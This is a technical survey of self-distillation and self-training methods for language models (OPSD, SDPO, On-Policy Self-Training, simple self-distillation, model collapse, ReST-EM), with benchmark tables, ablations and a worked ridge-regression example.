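forward KL = Σₐ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a) )

reverse KL = Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

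Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.001. That token adds about 1.7 to the forward KL and almost nothing to the reverse KL. Swapping the two probabilities swaps these contributions. Forward KL therefore pushes the student to give substantial probability to every token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse KL pushes it to avoid tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, but lets it settle on one of several good continuations.

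It is unclear from theory which divergence works best. Zhao and colleagues compared three on the 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition. A 1.7-billion-parameter model started at 36.7% and, after 100 training steps, scored 41.1% with forward KL, 35.0% with reverse KL and 39.0% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with a mixture of the two. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, derived their method from reverse KL but found that forward KL worked best in practice. Hübotter and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it made training more stable.

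Hübotter and colleagues give an example of how precise the teacher's signal can be. A user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, the model writes one that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With the feedback in its prompt, the model gives a much lower probability to the part of the code that sets the end of the range, and its other probabilities barely change. A pass/fail filter treats every token in an answer alike and leaves nothing to train on if all the attempts fail, whereas the teacher's probabilities show the student where even a failed attempt went wrong.

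To test how much on-policy training matters, Shenfeld and colleagues kept the teacher the same and changed only the training text, on a task that required choosing the right software tool for a request. Matching the teacher's probabilities along the student's answers worked best. Training on the teacher's own text, or matching its probabilities along that text, did worse but still beat plain finetuning on the demonstrations. Because the student has to generate fresh answers throughout training, the on-policy method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as plain finetuning and four times as long.

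### Solutions, error messages and demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on up to 30,000 maths problems with reference solutions. They compared OPSD with finetuning on the solutions and with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The figures below are average accuracies, in per cent, over three competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025):

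| Model | Start | Finetuning on solutions | GRPO, best checkpoints | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The scores in the "best checkpoints" columns are optimistic, because the team used the test scores to choose the best checkpoint separately for each competition. At the fixed point of 100 steps, only the smallest model gained clearly, and the 4B model gained 0.2 points. However, OPSD needs much less compute than GRPO, because it used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Longer answers didn't consistently help OPSD, probably because the start of an answer decides the approach and the teacher has less to correct later. Training beyond 100 steps could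 make accuracy fall sharply. Finetuning on the solutions made every model worse, which the team attributes to the models learning to reason less from short solutions.

Hübotter and colleagues' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), gives the teacher whatever a program's environment returns, such as a runtime error or a failed test. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the teacher also gets that attempt as a sample solution. SDPO scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generated answers. However, the team split training and validation by unit test, so the model trained on half of the tests for the same 131 problems on which it was later scored. The result therefore provides little evidence about performance on unseen problems, and it can't rule out overfitting.

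The team's science and tool-use experiments do use separate test questions. The feedback in these experiments was only whether an answer was right or wrong, so the only extra information the teacher had was a successful attempt from the same batch. SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, and its answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

The choice of feedback made a clear difference on the programming problems. After 60 training steps, students scored as follows:

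| Text in the teacher's prompt | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Test output | 39.9 |
| The student's own successful solution | 42.6 |
| Both | 48.3 |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 44.5 |

Including the failed attempt in the teacher's prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat it. Before training, the teacher's new program gave the same test output as the failed one in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the prompt left the attempt out.

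Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations to solve a different problem, catastrophic forgetting, the damage that finetuning on a new task often does to a model's older abilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on science questions, tool use and medical questions, one after another. With self-distillation, the model learned each task and kept the earlier ones, while with plain finetuning its performance on each task fell as soon as training on the next began.

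The model also learned facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were too recent for its original training data. On direct questions, plain finetuning on questions and answers scored 80% and self-distillation scored 89%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, they scored 80% and 98%. A student can also copy habits that make sense only for the teacher, such as opening with "Based on the text..." when the student has no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

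Small models benefit less because they make poorer use of the extra text. On science questions, self-distillation scored below plain finetuning at 3 billion parameters, four points above it at 7 billion and seven points above it at 14 billion. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Does the solution matter, or only the prompt?

A reference solution gives the teacher the answer, but it also changes how the teacher writes, so the student could be learning a style of reasoning that has little to do with the problem. Zhao and colleagues found signs of this in the 1.7B model, where the mean divergence between teacher and student was 0.85 on words such as "maybe", "wait" and "because", compared with 0.14 on numbers and mathematical terms. They capped how much any one token could add to the loss, and without the cap accuracy fell during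 training.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested the idea directly by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem. Its prompt stated that the example was not a hint. These are accuracies, in per cent, for Qwen3-4B, with its *thinking mode* (long written reasoning before the answer) switched off:

| Teacher's extra text | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
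|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| None | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Final answer only | 18.7 | 17.9 | 9.2 |
| Solution to the same problem | 30.8 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Solutions to other maths problems | 31.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| One solution to another problem, reused throughout | 35.8 | 31.9 | 17.7 |
| The same solution with an error added | 36.0 | 34.9 | 18.0 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7 | 20.2 | 8.7 |
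| A worked solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 2.3 |

Giving the teacher a solution to a different problem worked as well as giving it the matching solution, or better, even when the solution contained a mistake. The content of the extra text still mattered, because physics problems and trivial sums left the model worse than no training. The 8B model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 55.8% with solutions to other problems, compared with 45.0% with the matching solution.

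These gains come mostly from a change in behaviour. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same 8B model scored 75.8% on AIME 2024 with thinking mode on, so the training recovered part of an ability the model already had. Adhinarta and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so a gap of a few points between rows could be chance. In the second row, the teacher has the same weights and information as the student, so it should give almost no signal, yet the student's accuracy fell to about 1%. Something else in the recipe, such as the wording of the teacher's prompt or the cap on the loss, probably lowers accuracy. If so, a good example may help partly by offsetting that effect.

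### When self-distillation makes reasoning worse

Kaur and others (2026), as cited by Ichihara and colleagues, found that the method degraded models that reason at length, particularly when the teacher had a full reference solution. Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher*. A teacher with the whole solution is too certain about what comes next. It doesn't need to hesitate, check a step or try another approach, so it gives those moves a low probability. The student learns to skip them too, although it doesn't have the answer.

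Luo and colleagues' remedy is to show each teacher only part of the solution. They prepare several teachers, each with a different part, and choose one for every token. To test this approach, they let a teacher take over in the middle of a student's answer for up to 256 tokens, then had the student finish. The teacher that helped most at one point in an answer also helped most at another point only about half the time. In training, the teachers vote on whether the student's token was a good choice, and the method uses the teacher on the winning side that differs most from the student. This raised average accuracy on maths benchmarks by up to 5.9 points over the untrained model.

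Another remedy is to add a verifier. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, point out that a teacher can score each step of an answer highly even when the answer as a whole is wrong. They combine distillation with a GRPO-style reward, distil only on answers that score above their group's average, and reduce the weight of distillation late in training. They report better results than either GRPO or self-distillation alone. Hübotter and colleagues tried a simpler mix of distillation and reward, which helped a 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt an 8-billion-parameter one. A verifier is therefore probably most useful when the teacher is weak.

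Self-distillation doesn't always harm models that reason at length. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train one such model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical questions whose demonstrations contained no reasoning. The model's accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%, and its answers shortened only slightly, from 4,612 tokens to 4,180. Plain finetuning on the same data cut accuracy to 23.5% and length to 3,273 tokens. Because the demonstrations gave the teacher no reasoning to follow, this result fits the finding that full solutions do the most harm.

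### On-Policy Self-Training

All of these methods need solutions, tests or demonstrations from outside. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, by contrast, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own problems and solutions, given only topic names such as "college mathematics". The model cannot learn new facts this way, as the team acknowledges, but it can work out a solution once and then use it to teach the copy of itself that has to answer without one.

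Each round has four steps:

1. The model writes a problem on a given topic, a step-by-step solution and a final answer.
2. *Pseudo-verification* checks that the problem is sound. The model solves it again without seeing the solution, then rewords the problem and solves that version. The problem stays only if both answers match the original.
3. The *consensus gate* removes problems that are too easy. The current student attempts each problem several times, and if every attempt matches the answer, the problem goes.
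4. The student answers the remaining problems, and a teacher with the solution and answer in its prompt scores every token, as in OPSD.

The next round starts from the trained weights and uses new problems, with any repeats of earlier ones removed. Problems tend to get harder because the consensus gate always uses the current student. Pseudo-verification tests consistency, not correctness, so a mistake the model makes every time gets through. Partly for this reason, the team chose a bounded form of Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stops a few badly wrong tokens from dominating the loss.

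The teacher is an *EMA teacher*, where EMA stands for exponential moving average. After each training step, its weights φ move a little towards the student's weights θ:

φ ← (1 − β)φ + βθ

With β = 0.05, the teacher averages roughly the last 20 steps, so one bad batch hardly changes it. At β = 1, the teacher is the current student, so an error in one step becomes part of the target for the next.

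The main test used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic subjects. Answering without written reasoning, the model improved from 37.5% to 47.7% (the mean of three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). On the same self-written data, plain finetuning reached 38.3% and GRPO 37.3%. OPSD with human-written problems and solutions reached 49.6%, only slightly more than the 47.7% with self-written data.

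With written reasoning switched on, the model started at 69.9% on MMLU and gained only 1.2 points. Much of the large gain may therefore come from the model learning to answer immediately questions it could already solve by reasoning. But on GSM8K maths problems, the model improved even with reasoning on, from 72.7% to 80.9%, and the larger Gemma 4 E4B rose from 84.4% to 93.0%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model gained an average of six points across four benchmarks, so the method isn't specific to Gemma.

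The team then varied one part of the method at a time. All scores are for E2B on MMLU without written reasoning, in per cent:

| Part varied | Results |
|---|---|
| Rounds | 0: 37.5; 3: 43.1; 7: 47.7; 12: 46.2; 20: 46.2 |
| Teacher update rate β | 1 (no averaging): 38.1; 0.20: 44.2; 0.05: 47.7; 0.01: 45.2 |
| Problems per round | 57: 43.8; 171: 47.2; 285: 47.7; 570: 46.9 |
| Filters | none: 42.7; pseudo-verification: 45.4; both: 47.7 |
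| Teacher's extra text | none: 40.6; solution to another problem: 40.2; answer: 44.6; reasoning: 45.8; both: 47.7 |
| Model tested | student: 45.9; EMA teacher: 47.7 |

The gains ended after about seven rounds. Accuracy then dropped by 1.5 points and stayed there, which looks more like saturation than overfitting, since overfitting would normally keep lowering accuracy. The team chose seven rounds by comparing MMLU scores, so the main reported result is slightly inflated. Someone without a labelled test wouldn't know when to stop, and the team lists this as an open problem.

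Averaging the teacher's weights mattered more than any other choice. Without it, the method gained 0.6 points instead of 10.2. Hübotter and colleagues saw the same on programming problems. With the current student as teacher, SDPO peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. It reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the starting weights and 49.3% with an averaged (EMA) teacher. Zhao and colleagues also froze their teacher to keep training stable, but a frozen teacher cannot improve. In SDPO, where the teacher did improve, the student ended up more accurate than the teacher had been at the start.

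In Sick and colleagues' test, a solution to a different problem on the same topic was no better than no extra text, while the right solution added about seven points. Even with no extra text, the model gained 3.1 points, which the team attributes to the student learning from its own averaged weights. The result with the other problem's solution contradicts the view that any good worked example is enough. The difference from Ichihara and colleagues' result may come from the tasks. Competition maths rewards longer and more careful reasoning, which any good example can encourage, while MMLU without written reasoning depends more on knowing the particular answer.

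To see how much bad solutions hurt, the team switched off both filters and replaced some of the answers with wrong ones:

| Share of wrong answers | Plain finetuning | On-Policy Self-Training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| 25% | 38.1 | 42.1 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| 75% | 33.1 | 40.8 |

When 75% of the answers were wrong, plain finetuning lost 5.7 points and ended below the untrained model, while On-Policy Self-Training lost 1.9 points and stayed 3.3 points above the untrained model. Plain finetuning uses the wrong answer as the target, whereas On-Policy Self-Training only includes it as a hint in the teacher's prompt, where it changes the target only as far as the teacher rates it as plausible. Solutions the model writes for itself may do more harm than these wrong answers, because the model is more likely to rate its own mistakes as correct.

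Training on several subjects at once worked nearly as well as training on each separately. A single model trained on topics for MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, gained an average of 7.6 points on the three benchmarks, compared with 8.6 for three separate models. On four benchmarks that the topics didn't target, it gained 0.8 points on average but lost 4.9 points on one of them, MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where accuracy fell from 56.5% to 51.6%. MATH-500 accuracy fell 8.5 points after training on MMLU and HellaSwag topics but rose 7.6 points after training on MMLU and GSM8K topics. The common-sense topics may have displaced some mathematical skill, though the team didn't test the cause.

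## Training on raw outputs that nothing has improved

A model can also train on its own answers with no filter and no better-informed teacher. If it samples them at its ordinary temperature and keeps them all, the updates cancel out on average, so in theory the model should barely change. But some teams have reported large gains, while others have found that their models ended up repeating a single phrase. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the teams sampled the text and what they measured afterwards.

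### One round on unchecked code

The largest gain comes from Apple's simple self-distillation, in which Zhang and colleagues finetuned a model on its own unchecked solutions to about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. Qwen3-30B-Instruct wrote its solutions at a temperature of 1.6, above the recommended 0.7. To keep the text readable, they combined *top-k* sampling, which allows only the k most likely tokens at each step (k = 20), with *top-p* sampling, which allows only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (p = 0.8). They tested the finetuned model at a temperature of 0.9.

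They did the same with five other models, adjusting the settings for each. These are the scores on LiveCodeBench v6, in per cent:

| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7 | 16.2 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 | 57.8 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
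| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 80.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 | 74.4 | 86.1 | 88.0 |

In all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose by more than pass@1, so the training did more than sharpen the models' output distributions. The pattern doesn't hold for Llama or GPT-OSS, and on an older set of 374 problems, GPT-OSS's pass@5 fell slightly, from 83.4% to 82.1%. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, pass@1 rose 6.5 points on easy problems and 15.3 on hard ones.

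The benchmark has only 131 problems, so a gain of two or three points could be due to chance. The temperature search also used these problems, which probably inflates the headline figure. On the 374 older problems, the 30B model gained 8.5 points instead of 12.9, which is still a large gain for a method that doesn't check any answers.

Outside programming, the two 30B models stayed within about two points of their original scores. Smaller models' scores changed more. Qwen3-4B-Instruct dropped from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024 and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a shell-scripting test. Llama's AIME 2024 score fell from 4.7% to 0.3% because it often answered maths questions with a block of code and no final number.

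### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a *lock*, only one token is right. After "if n ==", for example, the model usually predicts the right value, but a long tail of wrong tokens still holds some probability. At a *fork*, several continuations would work. For example, a function body can open with a loop or a recursive call, and each leads to a different solution.

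A low temperature makes the model reliable at locks but leaves it almost no chance of trying the second or third option at forks. A higher temperature makes those options more likely but also makes wrong tokens more likely at locks, so no single temperature suits both.

Training on cut-off samples affects locks and forks differently. In the team's toy simulation, the right token at a lock has a probability of 75%, and 15 wrong tokens share the rest. Sampling with a top-p of 0.85 leaves only two tokens, so a student that copies the samples exactly gives the right token a probability of 94.8%. The chance of getting through three locks in a row then rises from 42% to 85%. At a fork, the same cut-off leaves five options, and the student keeps choosing among them. The student therefore does best at a higher temperature than the original model. Its best overall success rate was 13.8%, at a temperature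 of 2.09, compared with 8.3% at 0.64 for the original.

The team also proved that tuning the original model's sampling settings can't do the same. Any combination of temperature, top-k and top-p keeps some number of the most likely tokens at each position and raises their probabilities to a common power, which is the same at locks and forks. Finetuning can change the model's own probabilities by different amounts in different places.

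One of the team's tests doesn't fit this account well. They sampled at a temperature of 2.0 with no cut-offs, and about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code. Some turned into gibberish in several languages halfway through. Finetuning on this text still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1%. According to the same theory, a student that copied such samples exactly would behave like the original model at a higher temperature, which developers can get without training. So the gain must come partly from the ways the student differs from an exact copy, which the theory doesn't cover.

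### Repeating the round

Zhang and colleagues ran one round. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed up with five rounds, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. In each round, the model wrote 16 programs for each of 291 short Python tasks and trained on all the programs, right or wrong. The team then tested it on 500 other tasks.

With ordinary sampling, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 41.5% over the five rounds, while pass@64 fell from 72.0% to 70.4%. The number of structurally different correct programs among 64 attempts fell from 12.8 to 8.5 per task. The model got better at its usual solutions and lost some of the others. With sampling settings like Apple's, which combine a temperature of 1.5 with cut-offs, the model kept more variety, but pass@1 fell by 1.85 points.

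That result doesn't refute the single-round gains, because Long and colleagues used a much smaller model and a far narrower set of tasks, ran each design once, and tested every student at one fixed temperature, whereas Zhang and colleagues chose the test temperature to suit the student. It does show that the recipe can't simply be repeated. Long and colleagues' remedy uses 50 reference solutions to guide changes to the model's attention layers while it generates text. It kept 11.5 of the 12.8 different programs and still raised pass@1 to 40.3%, but it relies on outside information that raw self-training lacks.

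Looping is risky because temperatures multiply, as Zhang and colleagues proved: a student that exactly copies samples drawn at 0.8, and then samples at 0.8 itself, behaves like the original model at 0.64. Take three tokens with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Five rounds at 0.8 are equivalent to a temperature of about 0.33, which changes the probabilities to 95%, 4.5% and 0.2%. Five rounds at 1.6 are equivalent to about 10.5, which makes them nearly equal, at 37%, 33% and 30%. Cut-offs would limit the damage in the second case by excluding the worst tokens, but the probabilities of the remaining tokens would still even out. According to *Richness Is Not Evenness* (Srivastava, 2026), Marchi and colleagues proved in 2024 that retraining at a fixed temperature other than 1 ends in one of these two extremes unless each round includes enough fresh data.

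Sharpening can also occur at a temperature of exactly 1. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 3,000 trivia questions, finetuned it on those answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But the entropy of its answers, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible tokens, fell by 60% in four rounds.

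The team traced this to two ordinary choices. They sampled with a top-p of 0.95, so whenever one token had a probability of 95% or more, the model had to pick it. As the model sharpened, the share of tokens forced in this way rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds. They also trained on the answers twice in each round. The updates cancel out only when a model trains on samples from its current probabilities. By the second pass, the model has already moved towards these answers, and training on them again pushes it further.

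Removing these choices one at a time gave the following results:

| How the round worked | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Top-p of 0.95, two passes | 80% |
| No cut-off, two passes | 86% |
| Top-p of 0.95, two passes over half the answers | 88% |
| Top-p of 0.95, one pass | 94% |
| No cut-off, one pass | 100% |

The third and fourth rows use the same number of training steps, so training less doesn't fully explain the benefit of a single pass. The second and last rows come from one run each, but the last closely matches the theory, as entropy stayed level with exact samples and a single pass.

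Sharpening matters partly because the model also became surer of some wrong answers. Accuracy on the fifth of the test questions where it was most confident dropped from 86.7% to 80.0%. A developer who looked only at the accuracy score would miss this, as would one who later asked the model to filter its own answers by confidence. In a single run, training on only the more confident half of the answers sharpened the model faster than training on a random half.

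### Models that train on free text

In the experiments that gave model collapse its name, models mostly wrote free text rather than answers to chosen problems. Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, repeatedly had GPT-2 write a passage and then immediately trained it on that passage. Its loss on real Wikipedia text rose with each update, while its loss on its own text fell almost to zero. In one run, the model was still writing loose paragraphs about cannabis laws after 50 updates. After 100, it was writing near-identical sentences about a software release, and by update 133 its output was pure repetition. Collapse came sooner with higher learning rates and in larger versions of GPT-2. The setup was harsh, with one passage per update and a sampling temperature of 0.8, so the narrowing of the model's output distribution compounded quickly.

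Quality can rise while variety falls. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained a tiny model from scratch on 10,000 logic expressions that all evaluate to True, such as "not (True and False)". Each later model trained only on expressions generated by the previous one. The share of true expressions fell by about 20% in the first generation, then climbed until every expression was true by generation 6. But the expressions also grew more alike, and by generation 39 the model produced only one expression. A developer who tracked only correctness would have seen improvement after the first generation and missed the loss of variety. Mixing in real data slowed that loss but didn't stop it.

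Near a temperature of 1, the choice of measure can determine whether a model trained on its own text appears to gain or lose variety. Srivastava finetuned GPT-2 on its own text for nine generations, with five runs at each temperature. At a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, the model's vocabulary shrank by 43% in texts of equal length. But it used the remaining words more evenly, so a measure of variety that gives more weight to common words rose. Below a temperature of about 0.93, all the measures fell, and above about 1.04, they all rose.

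These are small or old models, so their collapse might simply reflect a weak starting point. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested this with OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and then continued its pretraining on them. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reading and common sense, in per cent:

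| Training text | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 65.3 |
| Own text, one round | 59.5 | 64.5 |
| Own text, three rounds | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| Real text from the next pretraining stage | 60.6 | 65.3 |
| More real text from the first pretraining stage | 66.3 | 65.1 |

Training on its own text improved neither model. Starting each passage from a few words of real text gave similar results, as did keeping only the passages with low, medium or high perplexity. GPT-4o, as judge, chose the original training text over the 7B model's in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% by the third.

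The losses are under two points over three rounds, far less severe than GPT-2's breakdown. The control with real text is also weaker than it first appears, because the 7B model's gain came mostly from one reading test (last row) and the 13B model gained nothing from real text either. The experiment therefore shows that training on a billion tokens of the model's own text is worse than training on the same amount of real text, but not that a better corpus would have improved the 13B model.

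Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when self-training works, it works because the people who designed the pipeline brought in outside information through their choices. Apple's result partly supports them. No one checked the solutions, but people picked 10,000 problems of the same kind as the test problems and tuned the temperature against a benchmark. But applying the same choices to the original model's sampling, without further training, gained about one point, so the information in those choices helped mostly through training.

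### Do a model's habits grow?

Training on raw outputs might strengthen a model's quirks even if its accuracy holds up. A slightly flattering model would write flattering text, and a successor trained on that text might learn to flatter more. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this happens. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.

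They first finetuned a model on a small set of examples to give it one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, hopelessness and contempt for humanity. In each later round, they finetuned a fresh copy of the initial model on answers written by the previous round's model. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in round 4 or later, the score was at least 15 points above the first finetuned model's.

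With ordinary finetuning, the traits mostly held steady or faded, and the exceptions were hard to reproduce. Superstitious optimism grew when the team started with 24 examples and sampled 30 or 40 answers per round, but it faded almost to nothing with 26 starting examples. Another trait, a mystical and effusive tone, stayed roughly level with 250 or 1,000 answers per round. When the team reran the cases where a trait had grown, starting from the same finetuned model, the trait grew again in 43 of 170 reruns. When they also redid the first finetuning step, it grew in only 1 of 170.

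Finetuning on free-form documents, a rough stand-in for pretraining on web text, amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials. When a trait grew, the writing usually got worse. For example, one model with maximum superstitious optimism answered almost entirely in lucky emojis.

Preference training gave different results. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues always marked the latest model's answer as preferred over the initial model's, as if users always liked the newest model best. When each round continued from the previous model's weights, traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The judge still found most answers coherent, although sentences became very short.

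Restarting from the initial model in each round mostly prevented this. The exception was training on a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

Continuing from the latest weights is probably not enough on its own to amplify a trait, since no trait grew when document finetuning did this on a 4-billion-parameter model. Imitation copies the previous model and loses a little each time, whereas DPO with a fixed rejected side pushes the model further from its starting point every round. The preference in this experiment was unrelated to quality, so it always selected for the same quirk. The exact rates may not carry over, because the experiments used only 12 test questions per trait and far less data than a commercial lab would use.

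### How training on predictions can help without new information

A model can improve by learning from its own unfiltered predictions in at least one setting. In *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) studied students that fit their teacher's predictions under *regularization*, a penalty that favours simpler solutions. They showed that each round leaves the student with fewer building blocks for its solution. A few rounds can therefore reduce overfitting, but further rounds cause underfitting, making the model too simple to match the real pattern.

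Ridge regression, which fits a line or plane with a penalty on large coefficients, makes this easy to follow. Suppose a label y depends on two features, x₁ and x₂, and the model has to minimise

Σ (y − a·x₁ − b·x₂)² + λ(a² + b²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let the true values be a = 1 and b = 0, so the second feature is irrelevant. In the training data, the features are uncorrelated, the squares of x₁ add up to 99, and the squares of x₂ add up to 1. Because x₂ barely varies, noise in the labels can easily distort b. Say that the fit without a penalty gives a = 1 and b = 2.

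With λ = 1, the penalty multiplies a by 99/(99 + 1) = 0.99 and b by 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. This first ridge fit is the teacher. The student then fits the teacher's predictions in place of the noisy labels, under the same penalty, and both coefficients shrink by the same factors again. The last column gives the total squared error against noise-free labels, which is 99(1 − a)² + b²:

| Fit | a | b | Error |
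|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.000 | 2.000 | 4.00 |
| Teacher | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.01 |
| Student, round 1 | 0.980 | 0.500 | 0.29 |
| Student, round 2 | 0.970 | 0.250 | 0.15 |
| Student, round 3 | 0.961 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| Student, round 4 | 0.951 | 0.063 | 0.24 |
| Student, round 9 | 0.904 | 0.002 | 0.91 |
| Student, round 29 | 0.740 | 0.000 | 6.71 |

The early rounds remove the noise in b much faster than they damage a, and the error is lowest in round 2. After that, almost no noise is left to remove, and each round only weakens the real effect. By round 29, the model is worse than the one with no penalty.

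Repeating a mild penalty separates the strong feature from the weak one more cleanly than applying a heavy penalty once. In a single fit, even the best value of λ, about 3.9, gives an error of 0.31, twice that of the round 2 student.

*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) starts from a more general version, in which the student's labels are a mixture:

ξ × (teacher's prediction) + (1 − ξ) × (original label)

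The table uses ξ = 1. Setting ξ above 1 moves the labels past the teacher's predictions, away from the original labels. In the example, ξ = 2 gives b = 0 and a = 0.970 after one round, with an error of 0.09, which is lower than the error after any number of rounds at ξ = 1. But choosing ξ well requires a way to measure the error, such as held-out data.

The gain here depends on the original labels containing noise that the teacher has partly absorbed, and on the penalty applying anew to each student. Furlanello and colleagues' image classifiers, which started afresh in each generation, came close to this setup, and their gains also ran out. A language model finetuned on its own answers usually starts from the teacher's weights, where it already matches the teacher, and nothing comparable pulls it towards a simpler solution. Cutting off improbable tokens may play a similar role, because it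 removes the weakest options first and leaves the strong ones nearly intact, but the ridge calculation doesn't show how many rounds this would help a language model.

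## Setting up repeated rounds: starting weights, data and sample counts

A developer who runs several rounds has to decide whether each round finetunes the original model again or continues from the latest one, and whether its training set replaces the previous one or adds to it. The developer also chooses how many answers to sample and keep for each problem, and whether to add new problems. ReST-EM and Think, Prune, Train are two recipes for training a model on its own correct answers. They differ most in their starting weights and in how many answers they keep.

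### ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues published ReST-EM in 2023, and the PaLM 2 models they used are now several generations old. The name combines Reinforced Self-Training, an earlier Google method, with expectation-maximization, a standard procedure in statistics. One round works as follows:

1. The current model, with a few worked examples in its prompt, writes 32 solutions to each maths problem or 64 programs for each coding problem, at a temperature of 0.7.
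2. A script discards every solution with a wrong final answer and every program that fails a unit test.
3. The script keeps at most 10 correct answers per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the training set.
4. The developers finetune the *original* model on the kept answers and use a validation set to decide when to stop.
5. The finetuned model writes the answers for the next round, which uses the same problems and none of the old answers.

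For one problem, let p(y) be the chance that the current model writes answer y, and let r(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 if it isn't. Before the cap of 10, the kept answers follow the distribution

q(y) = r(y) p(y) / Σ r(y′) p(y′)

which is the model's own distribution without the wrong answers. The denominator is the model's pass@1 on that problem. The theory behind expectation-maximization implies that the average logarithm of pass@1 over the training problems never falls from one round to the next, provided the new model fits the kept answers at least as well as the model that wrote them. The result covers only the training problems, so it offers no protection against overfitting.

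If a student could copy q exactly, after one round it would solve every problem for which the teacher had found a correct answer. Later rounds help partly because real students copy imperfectly, and partly because a better model finds answers to harder problems. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a 48% chance of at least one success in 32 samples. If the first round raises the rate to 5%, perhaps through practice on similar problems, the chance in the second round is 81%.

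The maths problems came from the 7,500 in MATH's training set, and the coding problems from the 2,342 introductory problems in APPS. On MATH, test accuracy rose in each of three rounds, though only slightly after the first. The total gain was 5.9 points for the small PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the large one. The large model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, rose at every k, so the training did more than sharpen its output distribution.

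On APPS, nearly all the gain came in the first round. In the second, accuracy fell on both the APPS test set and HumanEval, the 164 programming problems on which OpenAI tested Codex. Accuracy on the training problems rose linearly for both APPS and MATH. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, and note that APPS has about a third as many problems as MATH.

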